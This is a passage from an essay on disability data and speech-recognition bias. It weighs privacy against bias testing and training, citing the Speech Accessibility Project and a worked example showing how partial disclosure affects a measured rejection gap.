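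Companies can also use privacy as an excuse not to check for disability bias. Binns and Kirkham argue that the GDPR weakens this excuse because it provides a lawful route for handling sensitive data. They suggest that independent bodies, separate from commercial interests and monitored by public authorities, could hold disability data for testing. Disabled people's organisations could help run these bodies and use the results to challenge systems on behalf of people who cannot afford to sue.

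The Speech Accessibility Project shows how part of this can work. The University of Illinois recruited speakers with the help of patient organisations, and its ethics board approved the procedures. Zheng and colleagues report that about 40 parties signed a data-use agreement to join the 2025 competition. They received the recordings of 424 speakers for training and development. The organisers kept the recordings of the other 100 speakers on a private server and tested the teams' systems there.

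This voluntary approach made the competition's large gains possible, but an agreement protects speakers only if every recipient follows it and keeps the recordings secure. Speakers also can't easily withdraw after training, because deleting a recording does not remove what a model has already learned from it. The 100 speakers whose recordings are on the private server face much less of this risk, because the competing teams never received those recordings.

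### Testing, training and the choice to take part

The two sides disagree less than their general statements suggest. Mankoff and colleagues warn about disclosure but also call for data from people with multiple impairments. Duell-Piening wants people to decide for themselves what to disclose, as volunteers for a speech project do. The two sides disagree more sharply about data that people did not choose to give for this purpose, which Article 4a allows companies to use. The table separates three uses of disability data that people in this debate often treat as one.

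| Use | What it requires | Main risk to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a system | Fairly few volunteers, usually with labels | Low if the recordings stay on one secure server |
| Training a system | Many varied people, often without labels | Copies spread, and models may keep traces of them |
| Adjusting decisions about a person | That person's label, each time they use the system | The organisation knows about the impairment |

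Testing for bias works fairly well even if many people keep their disability private. Suppose 100 of a bank's 1,000 customers have impaired speech, and the voice check rejects 20 per cent of them and 2 per cent of everyone else, a gap of 18 percentage points. If half of the 100 disclose their impairment, the other 50 count as typical speakers and raise that group's rejection rate to 2.9 per cent. The measured gap is still about 17 points. This assumes that the voice check rejects those who disclose as often as those who don't. If people with severe impairments find it harder to hide them, the measured gap will overstate the true one, but the bank will still discover the problem.

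A supplier can therefore test for serious failures without requiring anyone to disclose a disability, and about 35 volunteers per group are enough to find a very large gap. Compulsory disclosure would add some precision, but it would also involve the coercion that Duell-Piening describes.

Training is affected more by who declines to share data. Someone with mildly slurred speech can keep their recordings private and still benefit from other people's, but someone whose speech resembles nobody else's cannot. In the 2026 speech competition, stroke survivors benefited from other people's recordings although they were the smallest group in the collection. Binns and Kirkham cite Morris's warning that AI systems may become even less inclusive when people withhold their disability status because of privacy fears, which are often justified.

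People who contribute recordings bear the risk, while much of the benefit goes to other speakers and to the companies that sell the software. People with insecure jobs or immigration status have the most to lose from disclosure, so a voluntary dataset will probably contain too few of them. Better protection, such as keeping recordings on a secure server and letting disabled people's organisations decide who may use them, could persuade some of these people to take part. Legal permission to use their data without asking them could make them less willing to tell a bank or an employer anything.
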